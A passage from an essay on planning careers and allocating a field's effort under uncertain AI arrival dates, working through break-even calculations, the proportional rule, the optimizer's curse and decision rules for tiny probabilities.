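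He also thinks five years is a short horizon for most people. He focuses on when a person's own impact will peak. If AI develops slowly, there may be important work for 10 or 15 years after AGI. He recommends that everyone plan over at least five to ten years.

The formula gives every year equal weight. If some years matter more than others, the analyst can replace each number of years with the total weight of those years. Training is then worthwhile if g is greater than the total weight of the years she spends training divided by the total weight of the later years in which the training helps.

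Levin's example in Multiplier is a two-year master's degree that makes a person 40% more effective. In a simplified version of his sum, a formula he doesn't use himself, the degree is worth doing if 0.4 times the weight on 2029–2036 exceeds the weight on the years before 2029.

| Weights | 0.4 × weight on 2029–2036 | Weight before 2029 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's decision shares | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 | 0.15 | Degree |
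| The same shares after Levin's leverage | 0.4 × 0.43 = 0.17 | 0.44 | Work |

The first result reverses if the multiplier on the early years is more than 0.18 ÷ 0.15 = 1.2. Levin's figure of 3 would have to be more than two and a half times too high for the degree to come out ahead. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to be worth taking.

If she could get the same 40% from a one-year course, it would be worth taking even with Levin's leverage. She would miss only half of the early weight, or 0.22, and gain 0.4 × (0.22 + 0.43) = 0.26. Before she gives up on training, she should find out whether she can get most of the benefit in half the time. Levin is on a four-year leave from his master's and says he probably won't go back.

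### A six-year doctorate

*Policy career planning in the age of imminent* argues that the next one to four years will be critical, and that a six-year PhD "seems insane" on that assumption. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), which gives the personal view of a careers adviser at Todd's organisation, reaches the much milder conclusion in its title.

The adviser used a Metaculus forecast that gave a 9% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, already existed and a 41% chance that it would arrive more than six years later. If work after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay leaves a person with 41 ÷ 91, or 45%, of their expected impact. A PhD would therefore be worth the delay if it made them a little more than twice as effective.

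This assumes that the share of expected working time left after six years equals the chance of having any left. The two are equal if AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, because someone who reaches year six can then expect as much time ahead as they could at the start. If the forecast has a long tail, as most do, the true share is somewhat higher.

The same calculation is easy to repeat for someone who starts in January 2027 and finishes at the end of 2032. Metaculus's current forecasts give only a few points on each curve, so figures taken from them are rough.

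| What the weights come from | Share left after 2032 | How many times more effective the PhD must make her |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's decision shares | 60% | 1.7 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | a little over 40% | about 2.4 |
| Greenblatt's shares with Levin's leverage | 32% | 3.1 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | under a third | over 3 |

The hurdle is nearly twice as high in some rows as in others. That difference matters to someone who expects a PhD to double their impact, but not to someone who expects it to make them ten times more effective, perhaps because their chosen career requires one.

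All these figures assume that a PhD student achieves nothing for six years. The adviser thinks this is badly wrong, because students often do useful research and a PhD is usually more like a junior research job than extra years of school. If the analyst would be half as useful during the PhD as in a job, the hurdle with Levin's leverage falls from 3.1 to about 2. People who skip the PhD also lose some time, because they spend their first years learning the basics.

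A reader of the 2023 post objected that earlier timelines should still mean fewer PhDs, because each candidate has to be better suited to one to justify it. This fits the adviser's own arithmetic, in which the forecast determines how much more effective a PhD has to make someone, and personal fit determines whether it will. The adviser is right that fit can matter more for a particular person, but a higher requirement will still rule out a good number of applicants overall.

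### Projects that may finish too late

Ord faced a similar decision about writing another book after *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's future. He estimates in Forethought that a book needs about five years to have a real impact. That includes planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for it to come out and then waiting at least another year for it to influence people. He used to think there was no time for another book.

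He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if he had unlimited time. It would still be the better choice if, before this discount, it was more than 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8) as valuable as his best quick project. He had the same worry before writing *The Precipice*, and many people who now work on the biggest risks have told him that it inspired them to do so.

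The discount depends heavily on the forecast. With Greenblatt's median of March 2031, a five-year project started now would keep a little under half its value, so it would have to be more than twice as good as a quick one to be worth choosing. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, after allowing for the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century. By their forecast, a 13-year project would keep about 80% of its value.

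In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that a five-year project might lose 20% or 50% of its expected value, but that this hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. Organisations, research fields, political movements and senior government careers can sometimes achieve that much, but only after years of work. Few people have such an option, and a 50% loss will usually decide a choice between two ordinary jobs.

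The 80% figure also leaves out two disadvantages of slow projects. It treats all of a book's influence as arriving in year five, but a book that influences readers over the following decade would lose more if AI arrived in year six. Work done now may also be worth more because fewer people are doing it, which Ord says can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. Allowing for all this, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time. He has no data for this, but reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose a good deal of value and still be the best.

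### Plans that work whatever the date

The analyst could avoid much of this arithmetic by choosing a plan whose value hardly depends on when AI arrives. For example, the plan that scores 5 in every scenario is worth 5.0 whatever probabilities she gives the three dates, so she doesn't have to reconsider it every time a new model or forecast comes out. Training is worth slightly more than this plan at present, but it would be worth less if her chance of early AI rose from 25% to 27% and the middle and late chances shrank in proportion.

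Someone campaigning for an international pause on AI development could argue that the pause is more urgent the sooner dangerous AI might arrive, and that the campaign has more time to succeed if AI is further off. Learning to manage people or to write clearly is also useful for most possible arrival dates.

But a plan's scores need to be high as well as consistent. A plan that scored 4 in every scenario would be worth less than any of the three in the table. It is also easy to call a plan robust without estimating what it would achieve at each date. Even the campaign for a pause would probably do much better in some scenarios than in others, since Ord expects that mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular.

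*Policy career planning in the age of imminent* suggests another way to make a plan depend less on a date. It compares the arrival of very powerful AI to March 2020, when governments suddenly had to respond to COVID-19. Some of the people who mattered most then had spent years preparing pandemic plans, while others had made no special preparations but were in the right place and reacted quickly. The paper recommends doing useful policy work now while keeping the contacts and flexibility to act when a crisis comes. The analyst can do this without knowing the month of the crisis, but she still needs a rough idea of how many years away it is, since contacts leave office and plans go out of date.

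### Why people with the same forecast choose different plans

The scores in the analyst's table apply only to her, though everyone could use the same probabilities. Qureshi (2026), introducing another interview with Todd, notes that a recent graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage, so people shouldn't all bet on the earliest date. If the official's direct work were worth twice as much as the analyst's in every scenario, it would score 8.4 units, and she should clearly start now unless the value of training or field-building rose just as much. If the graduate's direct work were worth half as much as the analyst's, it would score 2.1 units, and he should train or build a field.

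Age matters even if AI never arrives. The formula for training implies that a two-year degree is worthwhile for someone who will retire in eight years only if it raises their effectiveness by more than 33% (2 ÷ 6), while someone with 40 working years left needs a gain of only about 5% (2 ÷ 38). A forecast of early AI removes most of this difference. If both expect only seven useful years before AI arrives, both need a gain of 40%, so the forecast changes the young person's plans far more than the older person's.

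Skills and temperament can outweigh both. Todd suggests comparing jobs by their impact, how much the person would develop, how good they would be compared with others, how satisfying the work would be, and what it would teach them about which work suits them. A shorter horizon makes development and exploration less valuable, because there is less time to use what one learns, but it doesn't make being good at the job less important. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctorate in AI safety, warns that PhD students are often unhappy, work alone and get little feedback. A student who is miserable for four years may not gain as much effectiveness as the calculation assumed.

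The same author also describes people for whom a PhD is the right choice. Some want to become professors, which requires one, or to work in governance, where it can make them more credible. Others can't get a job at an AI safety organisation, or need the stable visa that several years of employment can provide. A PhD student may also take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in AI safety, while an AI safety organisation that turned the same person down would hire another safety researcher. For an applicant who is only slightly better than the next candidate, taking the job may therefore add very little even if AI arrives early, whereas the PhD could add several years of safety research that nobody else would have done.

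## Dividing a group's effort between scenarios

One person can usually put all her effort into her best plan, because a single career hardly changes how much the next person's work will achieve. But if a thousand people share a forecast and each picks the plan with the highest expected value, they may all prepare for the same scenario, and the last hundred to join will add very little. Those hundred might do more good preparing for a less likely scenario that almost nobody is working on.

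### The proportional rule

Suppose N people divide themselves among three scenarios, with x people working on each, and that returns are logarithmic. Each scenario has a weight, w, which is its probability times its tractability (how much a given percentage increase in effort raises the chance of success). Apart from a constant, the group's overall chance of success is:

w₁ × ln(x₁) + w₂ × ln(x₂) + w₃ × ln(x₃)

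One more person adds about w/x to this total. If w/x is higher for late AI than for early AI, the group gains by moving someone from early to late. It can go on making such moves until w/x is the same in every scenario, which happens when the number of people on each is proportional to its weight:

x = N × w ÷ (sum of all the weights)

If the scenarios are equally tractable, one with a 30% probability should therefore get 30% of the people. (If success would be worth more in some scenarios than in others, the group should multiply that into the weights too.)

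Differences in tractability may not change the split much. In the appendix to his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt points out that under logarithmic returns, tractability depends on how many orders of magnitude a problem's difficulty might span. If one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and another's three, the second would be only twice as tractable. If two equally likely scenarios differed this much, the less tractable one would get a third of the people and the other two-thirds.

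The split changes more if returns fall at a different rate. Suppose one more person adds w ÷ xʳ, where a larger r means that returns fall faster. Making these gains equal gives an x proportional to w^(1/r). With two scenarios weighted 80 and 20, the best splits are:

| How fast returns fall | What one more person adds | Share for the scenario weighted 80 | Share for the scenario weighted 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
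| Not at all | w | 100% | 0% |
| Slowly | w ÷ √x | 94% | 6% |
| Logarithmically | w ÷ x | 80% | 20% |
| Fast | w ÷ x² | 67% | 33% |

The top row roughly describes someone choosing her own career, because her work is too small a part of the total to lower returns noticeably.

All four rows assume that the first few people on a scenario achieve at least as much as later ones. That is false for a project that achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. If a treaty campaign needs 30 staff and the rule gives it 10, the group should either find the other 20 or drop the campaign.

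### Placing the next twenty people

Suppose the weights for early, middle and late AI are 30, 40 and 30. In a field of 100 people, 60 work on early AI, 25 on middle and 15 on late, and a funder can pay for 20 more people.

With 120 people, the ideal split would be 36, 48 and 36. Early AI already has 60 people, 24 more than its share, so none of the 20 newcomers should join it. Adding them to the 25 and 15 people already working on the other two scenarios makes 60, and dividing those in the ratio 40 to 30 gives about 34 and 26.

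| Scenario | Weight | People now | Weight ÷ people now | Newcomers | People afterwards | Weight ÷ people afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 0 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 40 | 25 | 1.60 | 9 | 34 | 1.18 |
| Late | 30 | 15 | 2.00 | 11 | 26 | 1.15 |

If the newcomers arrived one at a time and each went where they could add most, the first four would choose late AI and the fifth would choose the middle scenario. Nobody would have a reason to join early AI until the field reached 200 people, when 60 would be 30% of it.

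Some of the 60 people already working on early AI should consider moving as well. Each of them adds about 0.50, while a newcomer to either of the other scenarios still adds more than 1.1 after the funder has placed her 20. Moving would be worthwhile for anyone who would keep at least about 43% of their effectiveness (0.50 ÷ 1.15), but not for a specialist who would have to start again from nothing.

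The funder doesn't need to get the numbers exactly right. If all 20 newcomers worked on late AI, they would achieve about 12% less than with the best split, compared with 70% less if they all worked on early AI.

### Leaving neglectedness out of the weights

The figures of 30, 40 and 30 are not adjusted for how neglected each scenario is, because the funder accounts for that when she divides each figure by the number of people already working on that scenario. This gives 0.50, 1.60 and 2.00, which rescale to 12%, 39% and 49%. These are the planning weights for the next newcomer, who should therefore work on late AI.

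Using these figures as targets for the whole field would be a mistake. A funder who did so would aim for 27 people on the middle scenario and 33 on late AI, so she would send 2 newcomers to the middle scenario and 18 to late AI. The late scenario would then look much more crowded, and when she recalculated the following year, her targets would shift back towards the middle scenario.

### Future recruits and transfer

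Today's headcount can also mislead her, for two reasons.

Cotton-Barratt's model counts all the effort a problem will receive before people need the solution. The example assumes that nobody else will join, which is least plausible for late AI. Suppose that other people will eventually bring the middle scenario up to 50 and the late one up to 90, while the early one stays at 60. Weight divided by people is then 0.50 for early, 0.80 for middle and 0.33 for late, so all 20 newcomers should join the middle scenario. The late scenario, which had looked like the best place for the next person, is now the worst. But MacAskill and Taylor point out in their Forethought note that future recruits can't replace present ones in work that has to start early.

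The second complication is that work on one scenario can also help in others. Greenblatt expects work aimed at early AI to keep much of its value if AI arrives later. Suppose it keeps a quarter of its value in each of the other two scenarios, and that other work doesn't transfer. The 60 people on early AI then count as 15 extra people on each of the others, which brings the middle scenario to 40 people and late AI to 30. Someone working on the middle scenario adds 40 ÷ 40 = 1, and someone working on late AI adds 30 ÷ 30 = 1. Someone working on early AI adds 0.50 there and 0.25 in each of the others, also for a total of 1.

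The next newcomer could therefore work on any of the three scenarios. If work on early AI keeps more than a quarter of its value in the other scenarios, she should choose early AI. A planner who agrees with Greenblatt about transfer can reasonably want more people on early AI even when 60% of the field already works on it.

### Separate efforts or one compromise

Instead of dividing its effort, a group could look for one strategy that does fairly well whenever AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt leans towards separate efforts because he expects the best work for each scenario to be very different. If AI is coming soon, people should work directly on technical problems, such as how to give an AI the right values. They may also have to guess what kind of AI it will be, so that they solve at least some cases in time. If AI is decades away, they can look for a more general solution and encourage others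 to take up careers in the field, which may take decades to pay off. A single strategy might be too slow to help if AI arrives early, and narrower than it needs to be if AI arrives late.

Once the group has reached its best split, one more specialist adds the same amount in every scenario. A compromise project is then better if its usefulness in each scenario, as a percentage of a specialist's, adds up to more than 100%. Someone on a compromise project who is 40% as useful as a specialist for early AI and 40% as useful as one for late AI is worth 0.8 specialists, so the group would do better to hire a specialist. If both figures are 60%, that person is worth 1.2 specialists, and the compromise is better. US government policy may meet this condition, since Delaney thinks it matters on nearly all timelines. He thinks work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, while Chinese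 domestic policy and the policies of middle powers matter more on medium and longer ones.

### Who should take which scenario

Delaney thinks staff at AI companies and in key government posts should prepare for very early AI, while school pupils should prepare for later AI, even if they all agree on how likely each date is.

Suppose that, after allowing for probability, a company employee would achieve 6 units by preparing for early AI or 3 by preparing for late AI, while a student would achieve 1 for early AI or 2 for late AI. If the employee prepares for early AI and the student for late AI, they achieve 8 units together. If each divides their time equally, they achieve 6, and if they swap scenarios, they achieve 4. The employee is also better than the student at preparing for late AI, but would have to give up more valuable work on early AI to do it.

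Ord also favours specialisation. Wiblin (2026) interviewed him in July and reports that he rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He thinks people can reasonably choose one horizon, as long as they don't treat it as certain and not everyone chooses the same one. His example is building a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if AI were two years away but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away. European officials are much better placed to work on that than staff at an American company.

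Nobody assigns people to scenarios, so a group can end up badly divided even if all its members accept this argument. Funders and careers advisers are in the best position to correct an imbalance because they can see many plans at once. Ord asks them to consider the whole portfolio. A reader of Delaney's post suggested a table with a row for each kind of work, a column for each range of dates, and a rough rating of high, medium or low leverage in each cell. Funders could compare the table with where people work and look for promising gaps.

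Small groups have a better reason to concentrate on one scenario. A commenter on *how i hope the ea community will respond to the ai bubble* wishes effective altruism were large enough to hedge more, but thinks it is reasonable to stake its few hundred people and few hundred million dollars a year on a potentially very important problem that nobody else is tackling effectively. The proportional rule supports this when a group is a small part of its field, because the rule applies to everyone's combined work on the problem. In the earlier example, a group of four newcomers should therefore all have gone to late AI. This reasoning doesn't apply to a group that makes up most of its field, because its own choices largely determine which scenarios are crowded.

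### How the field divides its effort now

Ord suspects that professionals who work on AI's risks may be betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it. He isn't sure, because the full range of their work is hard to know. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, he reports seeing many more appeals for work aimed at very early AI than for work aimed at late AI, though appeals are only indirect evidence of what people do. He doesn't have this worry about governments, civil society and universities, and wants them to do more to prepare for early AI.

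A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared, disagrees about the professionals, arguing that many people who research problems other than alignment assume there is plenty of time. The commenter has seen almost no research reports on those problems that discuss how to solve them if AI comes soon. The commenter also thinks the field spends too much on alignment compared with efforts to delay dangerous AI, which look better the less time there is to solve alignment.

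Ord and the commenter could both be right. A researcher may expect AI by 2029 and still work on a project that won't help anyone until 2035. If Ord judges by the scenario people talk about, he will count her as working on early AI, but the commenter, who looks at whether the work would help in time, will not.

Levin's calculation puts 44% of the weight on the years before 2029, and he isn't sure that the field's effort is far from the split it implies. But his figures include a bonus for neglectedness, so they are suited to deciding where one more person should go rather than how many people each period should have. Without the bonus, the target for the years before 2029 would be lower, so a field that matched his percentages might have too many people working on early AI.

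Searches for figures from 2025 and 2026 found no breakdown of the field's money or staff by scenario. Delaney says such an analysis could be interesting but doesn't offer one.

The closest evidence comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker whose survey Levin adapted. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Claire Zabel has launched a team to work out what the organization should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across different arrival dates. In a job advertisement, Coefficient Giving says Zabel's team looks for projects that would be especially important if AI came soon and that the other teams don't cover well enough. That is a sensible way to fill gaps, but neither document gives the team's share of the budget.

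Coefficient Giving publishes some totals by theme. It reported $40 million in technical AI safety grants for 2024 and expected more than $130 million for 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The final 2025 figure was over $150 million, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page advertising a fellowship with the team. Spending on this theme nearly quadrupled in a year, but the totals don't show whether the balance moved towards early or late AI, because technical research can be aimed at AI in 2028 or in 2040.

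Even a complete headcount wouldn't settle the argument, because people would compare it with different forecasts. Suppose it showed that half of all effort was aimed at AI arriving within five years. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving that soon, while Greenblatt gives about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by then, which is a somewhat different milestone. If the scenarios were equally tractable and work on one had no value in another, Ord should conclude that the field had about two and a half times the right number of people working on early AI, and Greenblatt should conclude that the number was about right.

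## Testing the answer when the inputs are guesses

The policy analyst's best plan was training, at 5.1 units, followed by field-building at 4.7 and direct work at 4.2. Every probability and score behind those totals is a guess, and the totals are close. She may not be able to improve the guesses much, but she can use break-even analysis to work out how far each one would have to move before she should choose a different plan.

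### Finding the input that changes the decision

She can start with the chance of early AI, e, and keep the middle and late scenarios in their present ratio of 35 to 40. If AI doesn't arrive early, direct work is then worth 2.93 units on average and training 6.47. The two plans tie when:

8e + 2.93 × (1 − e) = e + 6.47 × (1 − e)

The solution is e = 0.335, so direct work overtakes training once the early scenario passes about 34%. Repeating the exercise for other inputs gives:

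| Input | Her guess | Break-even | Plan that takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI | 25% | 34% | Direct work |
| Chance of late AI, with early AI fixed at 25% | 40% | 44% | Building a field |
| Score of direct work if AI is early | 8 | 11.6 | Direct work |
| Score of field-building if AI is late | 10 | 11 | Building a field |
| Score of training if AI arrives in the middle | 7 | 5.9 | Building a field |

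Her choice is more sensitive to the late scenario than to the early one, though most arguments about timelines are about early AI. If she has underrated field-building in the late scenario by only a tenth, training no longer comes out ahead. She might learn more from people who have built research fields than from another forecast.

Changing one input at a time also makes the plan look safer than it is, because several guesses can be wrong together. If direct work scored 10 in the early scenario instead of 8, it would overtake training when the probability of that scenario reached 28% rather than 34%.

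Reasonable forecasters fall on both sides of the 34% threshold. Suppose the early scenario ends in early 2031, which gives the analyst two years to train and about two more to find a senior post and achieve something in it. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI a similar chance by 2039, so she should train if either forecast is right. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated by March 2031, and the Metaculus median for the first general AI falls a few months before that. Under either of these forecasts, she should start direct work. The forecasts cover different milestones, but the milestones don't differ enough to put all the forecasters on the same side of the threshold.

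The answer also depends on when the early scenario ends. If it ended in January 2029, Greenblatt's figure would be a little over 25%, which would probably put him below the threshold, as Ord is. AI Futures Project, whose range for AI before 2028 starts at 35%, would stay above it.

If the analyst trusts Ord and Greenblatt equally, her chance of early AI is 35%, almost exactly the break-even point. Direct work is then worth 4.7 units and training just under 4.6, so the choice hardly matters. It would matter much more if she knew which of them was right. At Greenblatt's 50%, training is worth 1.7 units less than direct work, and at Ord's 20% it is worth 1.4 more. Finding out before she chose would be worth about 0.7 units, so she has some reason to prefer a first step that she can reverse.

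### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

People who pick the option with the highest estimate tend to pick one they have overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this problem in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Break-even analysis does not correct for it, because it assumes that a guess is equally likely to be too high or too low, which is usually wrong for the top-ranked plan.

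*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example of the curse. Three options all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each one with a random error whose standard deviation (its typical size) is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

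The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, and that true value is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. So, on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and it is generally higher.

If the analyst's three plans were equally good and her errors were typically 2 units, the winning estimate would be about 1.7 units too high (0.85 × 2). Her 5.1 might really be 3.4, which matters if she is deciding whether the plan justifies moving away from her family. The curse weakens when the options really differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some of their faulty simulation results. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected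 disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time.

A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate, not in a bad decision. This holds when all the estimates are about equally uncertain, because the highest is then still the best bet. When some are much less certain than others, the choice itself can be wrong. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One had a reliable label of 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels had large random errors, and the highest label was 60.

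The blogger titotal tested the same effect in *The best cause will disappoint you* by simulating 30 charitable projects, half of them well understood and half speculative. The true effects of the two halves had the same average and spread, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. The project with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

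Errors in different estimates can also be linked. Smith and Winkler expected the curse to weaken when the same mistake raises every estimate, and to strengthen when a mistake raises one and lowers another. If the analyst overrates how much anyone can do about AI, all three of her plans look too good. If she overrates the chance of early AI, direct work looks too good and the other two look too bad, so an error in her timeline is especially likely to make the wrong plan rank first.

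### Shrinking a speculative estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner would have expected before doing the analysis. In the version that titotal uses, this is a weighted average:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

Suppose plans like the analyst's are worth 4 units on average, with a spread of 2. She estimates training at 5.1 units and thinks her typical error is 1 unit. A friend then proposes founding an international institute, which the analyst estimates at 8 units, with a typical error of 4.

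- Training: α = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, so the adjusted estimate is 0.8 × 5.1 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.88
- Institute: α = 1 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.2, so the adjusted estimate is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.80

The institute looked more than 50% better than training before the adjustment, but slightly worse after it. It would need an estimate above 8.4 to come out ahead.

The result depends on the spread of true values, which nobody observes directly. If institutes vary more than ordinary career plans, with a spread of 4, α rises to 0.5 and the institute is worth 6 units. Anyone who agrees with Ord that a few slow projects have many times the impact of quick ones should shrink high estimates for slow projects much less. titotal adds that the shape of the distributions and any extra checking a planner has already done also matter. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because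 of these difficulties, but it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because that result rests mostly on follow-ups to a single experiment.

A rough correction is still useful for leverage, which is usually the least certain input. MacAskill, Taylor and Levin all doubted their own figures. A multiplier of 1 would mean that the date makes no difference, so a planner who only half trusts Levin's multipliers can move them halfway towards 1. Halfway on a scale of ratios is the square root, so his multiplier of 3 for the years before 2029 becomes 1.73, and his 1/3 for the years after 2036 becomes 0.58. The planning weight on the years before 2029 falls from 44% to 28%, and the weight on the years after 2036 rises from 13% to 25%. Starting work at once still beats Levin's two-year master's degree, because that result needed a multiplier of only 1.2.

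### Rules that leave out probabilities

If the forecasts disagree this much, the analyst might prefer a rule that doesn't use them, such as maximin, which ranks plans by their worst result. The worst results are 2 for direct work, 1 for training and 0 for field-building, so direct work ranks first. The other results in the table don't affect the ranking, so a plan that scored 2.1 in every scenario would beat direct work, even though its expected value is only half that of direct work.

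Minimax regret compares each plan with the best one for the scenario that occurs. If AI arrives late, someone who chose direct work gets 2 units instead of the 10 she could have had from field-building, a regret of 8. The rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work now | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
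| Training first | 7 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Building a field | 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Training wins narrowly, and the result depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose someone adds an emergency campaign that scores 12 if AI arrives early and nothing otherwise. Training's regret in the early scenario rises to 11, the campaign's largest regret is 10, and direct work wins with a largest regret of 8. The analyst would switch from training to direct work because of a plan she was never going to choose.

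Ben-Haim teaches another approach, in which the planner first decides what result would be good enough. She then picks the plan that can tolerate the largest errors before it falls short. In its simplest form:

robustness = (estimate − result she needs) ÷ typical error

Suppose the analyst needs at least 3 units. Training scores (5.1 − 3) ÷ 1 = 2.1 and the institute scores (8 − 3) ÷ 4 = 1.25, so training is safer. If she needs 4.5 units, training scores 0.6 and the institute scores 0.875, so she should gamble on the institute. The better choice changes when she needs about 4.1 units. This method suits people with a real threshold, such as a founder who has to show results to keep her funding. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible has no obvious threshold to use.

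Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for problems such as water and climate policy, where experts can't agree on probabilities. They use computer models to test a candidate plan in many possible futures. They look for what the futures where it fails have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They wait until the end to ask how likely those failures would have to be to justify the cost of protecting against them.

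The analyst can do a small version of this by hand. Training fails if AI arrives early, so she looks for a plan that does better there. Doing direct work first, and training later if there is still time, scores 8 if AI arrives early, 3 if it arrives in the middle period and 6 if it arrives late. Its worst score is higher than the worst score of any plan in the table, and its largest regret is 4. Compared with training, it gains 7 units in the early scenario, loses 4 in the middle one and does equally well in the late one, so training is better only if the middle scenario is more than 1.75 times as likely as the early one. Ord and Greenblatt could agree on this threshold even if they disagreed about every probability.

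Defenders of expected value reply that choosing a plan without using probabilities still implies a judgment about them. An analyst who chooses direct work over training is acting as if the chance of early AI were above 34%, whatever her reasons. Under maximin, she would choose direct work even if she thought the chance was 1%, when its expected value would be 3.0 units and training's would be 6.4. She also has to decide which scenarios to include. If she added one in which AI arrives next month and every plan scores zero, all the plans would tie under maximin. To avoid that, she has to exclude the scenario as too unlikely, which is a judgment about its probability.

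That reply is convincing against using maximin or minimax regret to make the final choice. It is weaker against Lempert's method, which brings in probabilities once the planner knows which ones matter. Deciding whether one scenario is nearly twice as likely as another is much easier than assigning an exact percentage to each.

### When the probability is tiny

Expected value can also mislead when a very large payoff is very unlikely. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. The man is almost certain the mugger is lying. But whatever tiny probability he gives to the promise being kept, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

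Bradley Monton concludes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the payoff. One of his arguments is that we live only once. Someone who could take the same long shot millions of times would win about as often as the odds predict, but a person who takes a few in a lifetime will almost certainly lose every time.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to decide when a probability is too small to justify pursuing a large payoff. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them her chance of living any longer is below one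 in 10²¹. She must either refuse at least one trade that multiplies the payoff by ten for a tiny extra risk, which the paper calls timid, or accept near-certain death for a chance at an astronomical prize, which it calls reckless. Her only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Ignoring small probabilities is a timid view, and its simplest version fails. An even chance of ten happy years is made up of countless slightly different possible lives, each with a tiny probability. If the woman ignores them all, the offer is worth nothing to her. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that anyone who discounts needs a procedure for telling such harmless cases from the troublesome ones, and that one kind of procedure leads back to the extreme verdicts that discounting was meant to prevent.

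Timid views also go wrong at ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes it so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 otherwise. This is surely an improvement, and so is a second change that raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, a win saves a vast number of people 99% of the time and nobody otherwise. A timid theory can prefer the original raffle, although every change was an obvious improvement. Beckstead and Thomas don't recommend reckless theories either, because those rank any chance of an infinite payoff above any certain finite one.

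Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless side, mainly because he finds the alternatives worse. He gives little weight to the feeling that this is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He grants that Monton's argument has some force when a person chooses only for her own sake, but argues that how well the world goes depends on a great many decisions by different people, and if they all take good long shots, some will succeed.

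Little of this dispute affects how a planner should treat early AI. A scenario with a 10% probability is far more likely than the mugger keeping his promise, and no sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities would exclude it. The tiny probability in her calculation is the chance that her own work decides the outcome.

Suppose early AI has a 10% chance, and a year of the analyst's work would raise the chance of success in that case by one in 100,000. Her overall chance of making the difference is then one in a million. If AI arrives late, which has a 90% chance, a year's work adds only one in a million, for an overall chance of 0.9 in a million. Preparing for early AI is slightly better. If she ignored every chance below one in 10,000, both figures would become zero, and she couldn't use them to choose which scenario to prepare for. The same rule would count against working on AI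 at all, and against voting.

Even that depends on how she describes the choice. If she lists the outcomes as success and failure, neither has a tiny probability, so the rule excludes nothing, and her work still counts as raising the chance of success in the early scenario from, say, 50% to 50.001%. If she asks about the chance that she personally makes the difference, the rule removes her whole contribution. Ten thousand people who each added 0.001 percentage points would together raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, and they would lose that whole increase if each of them ignored their own part.

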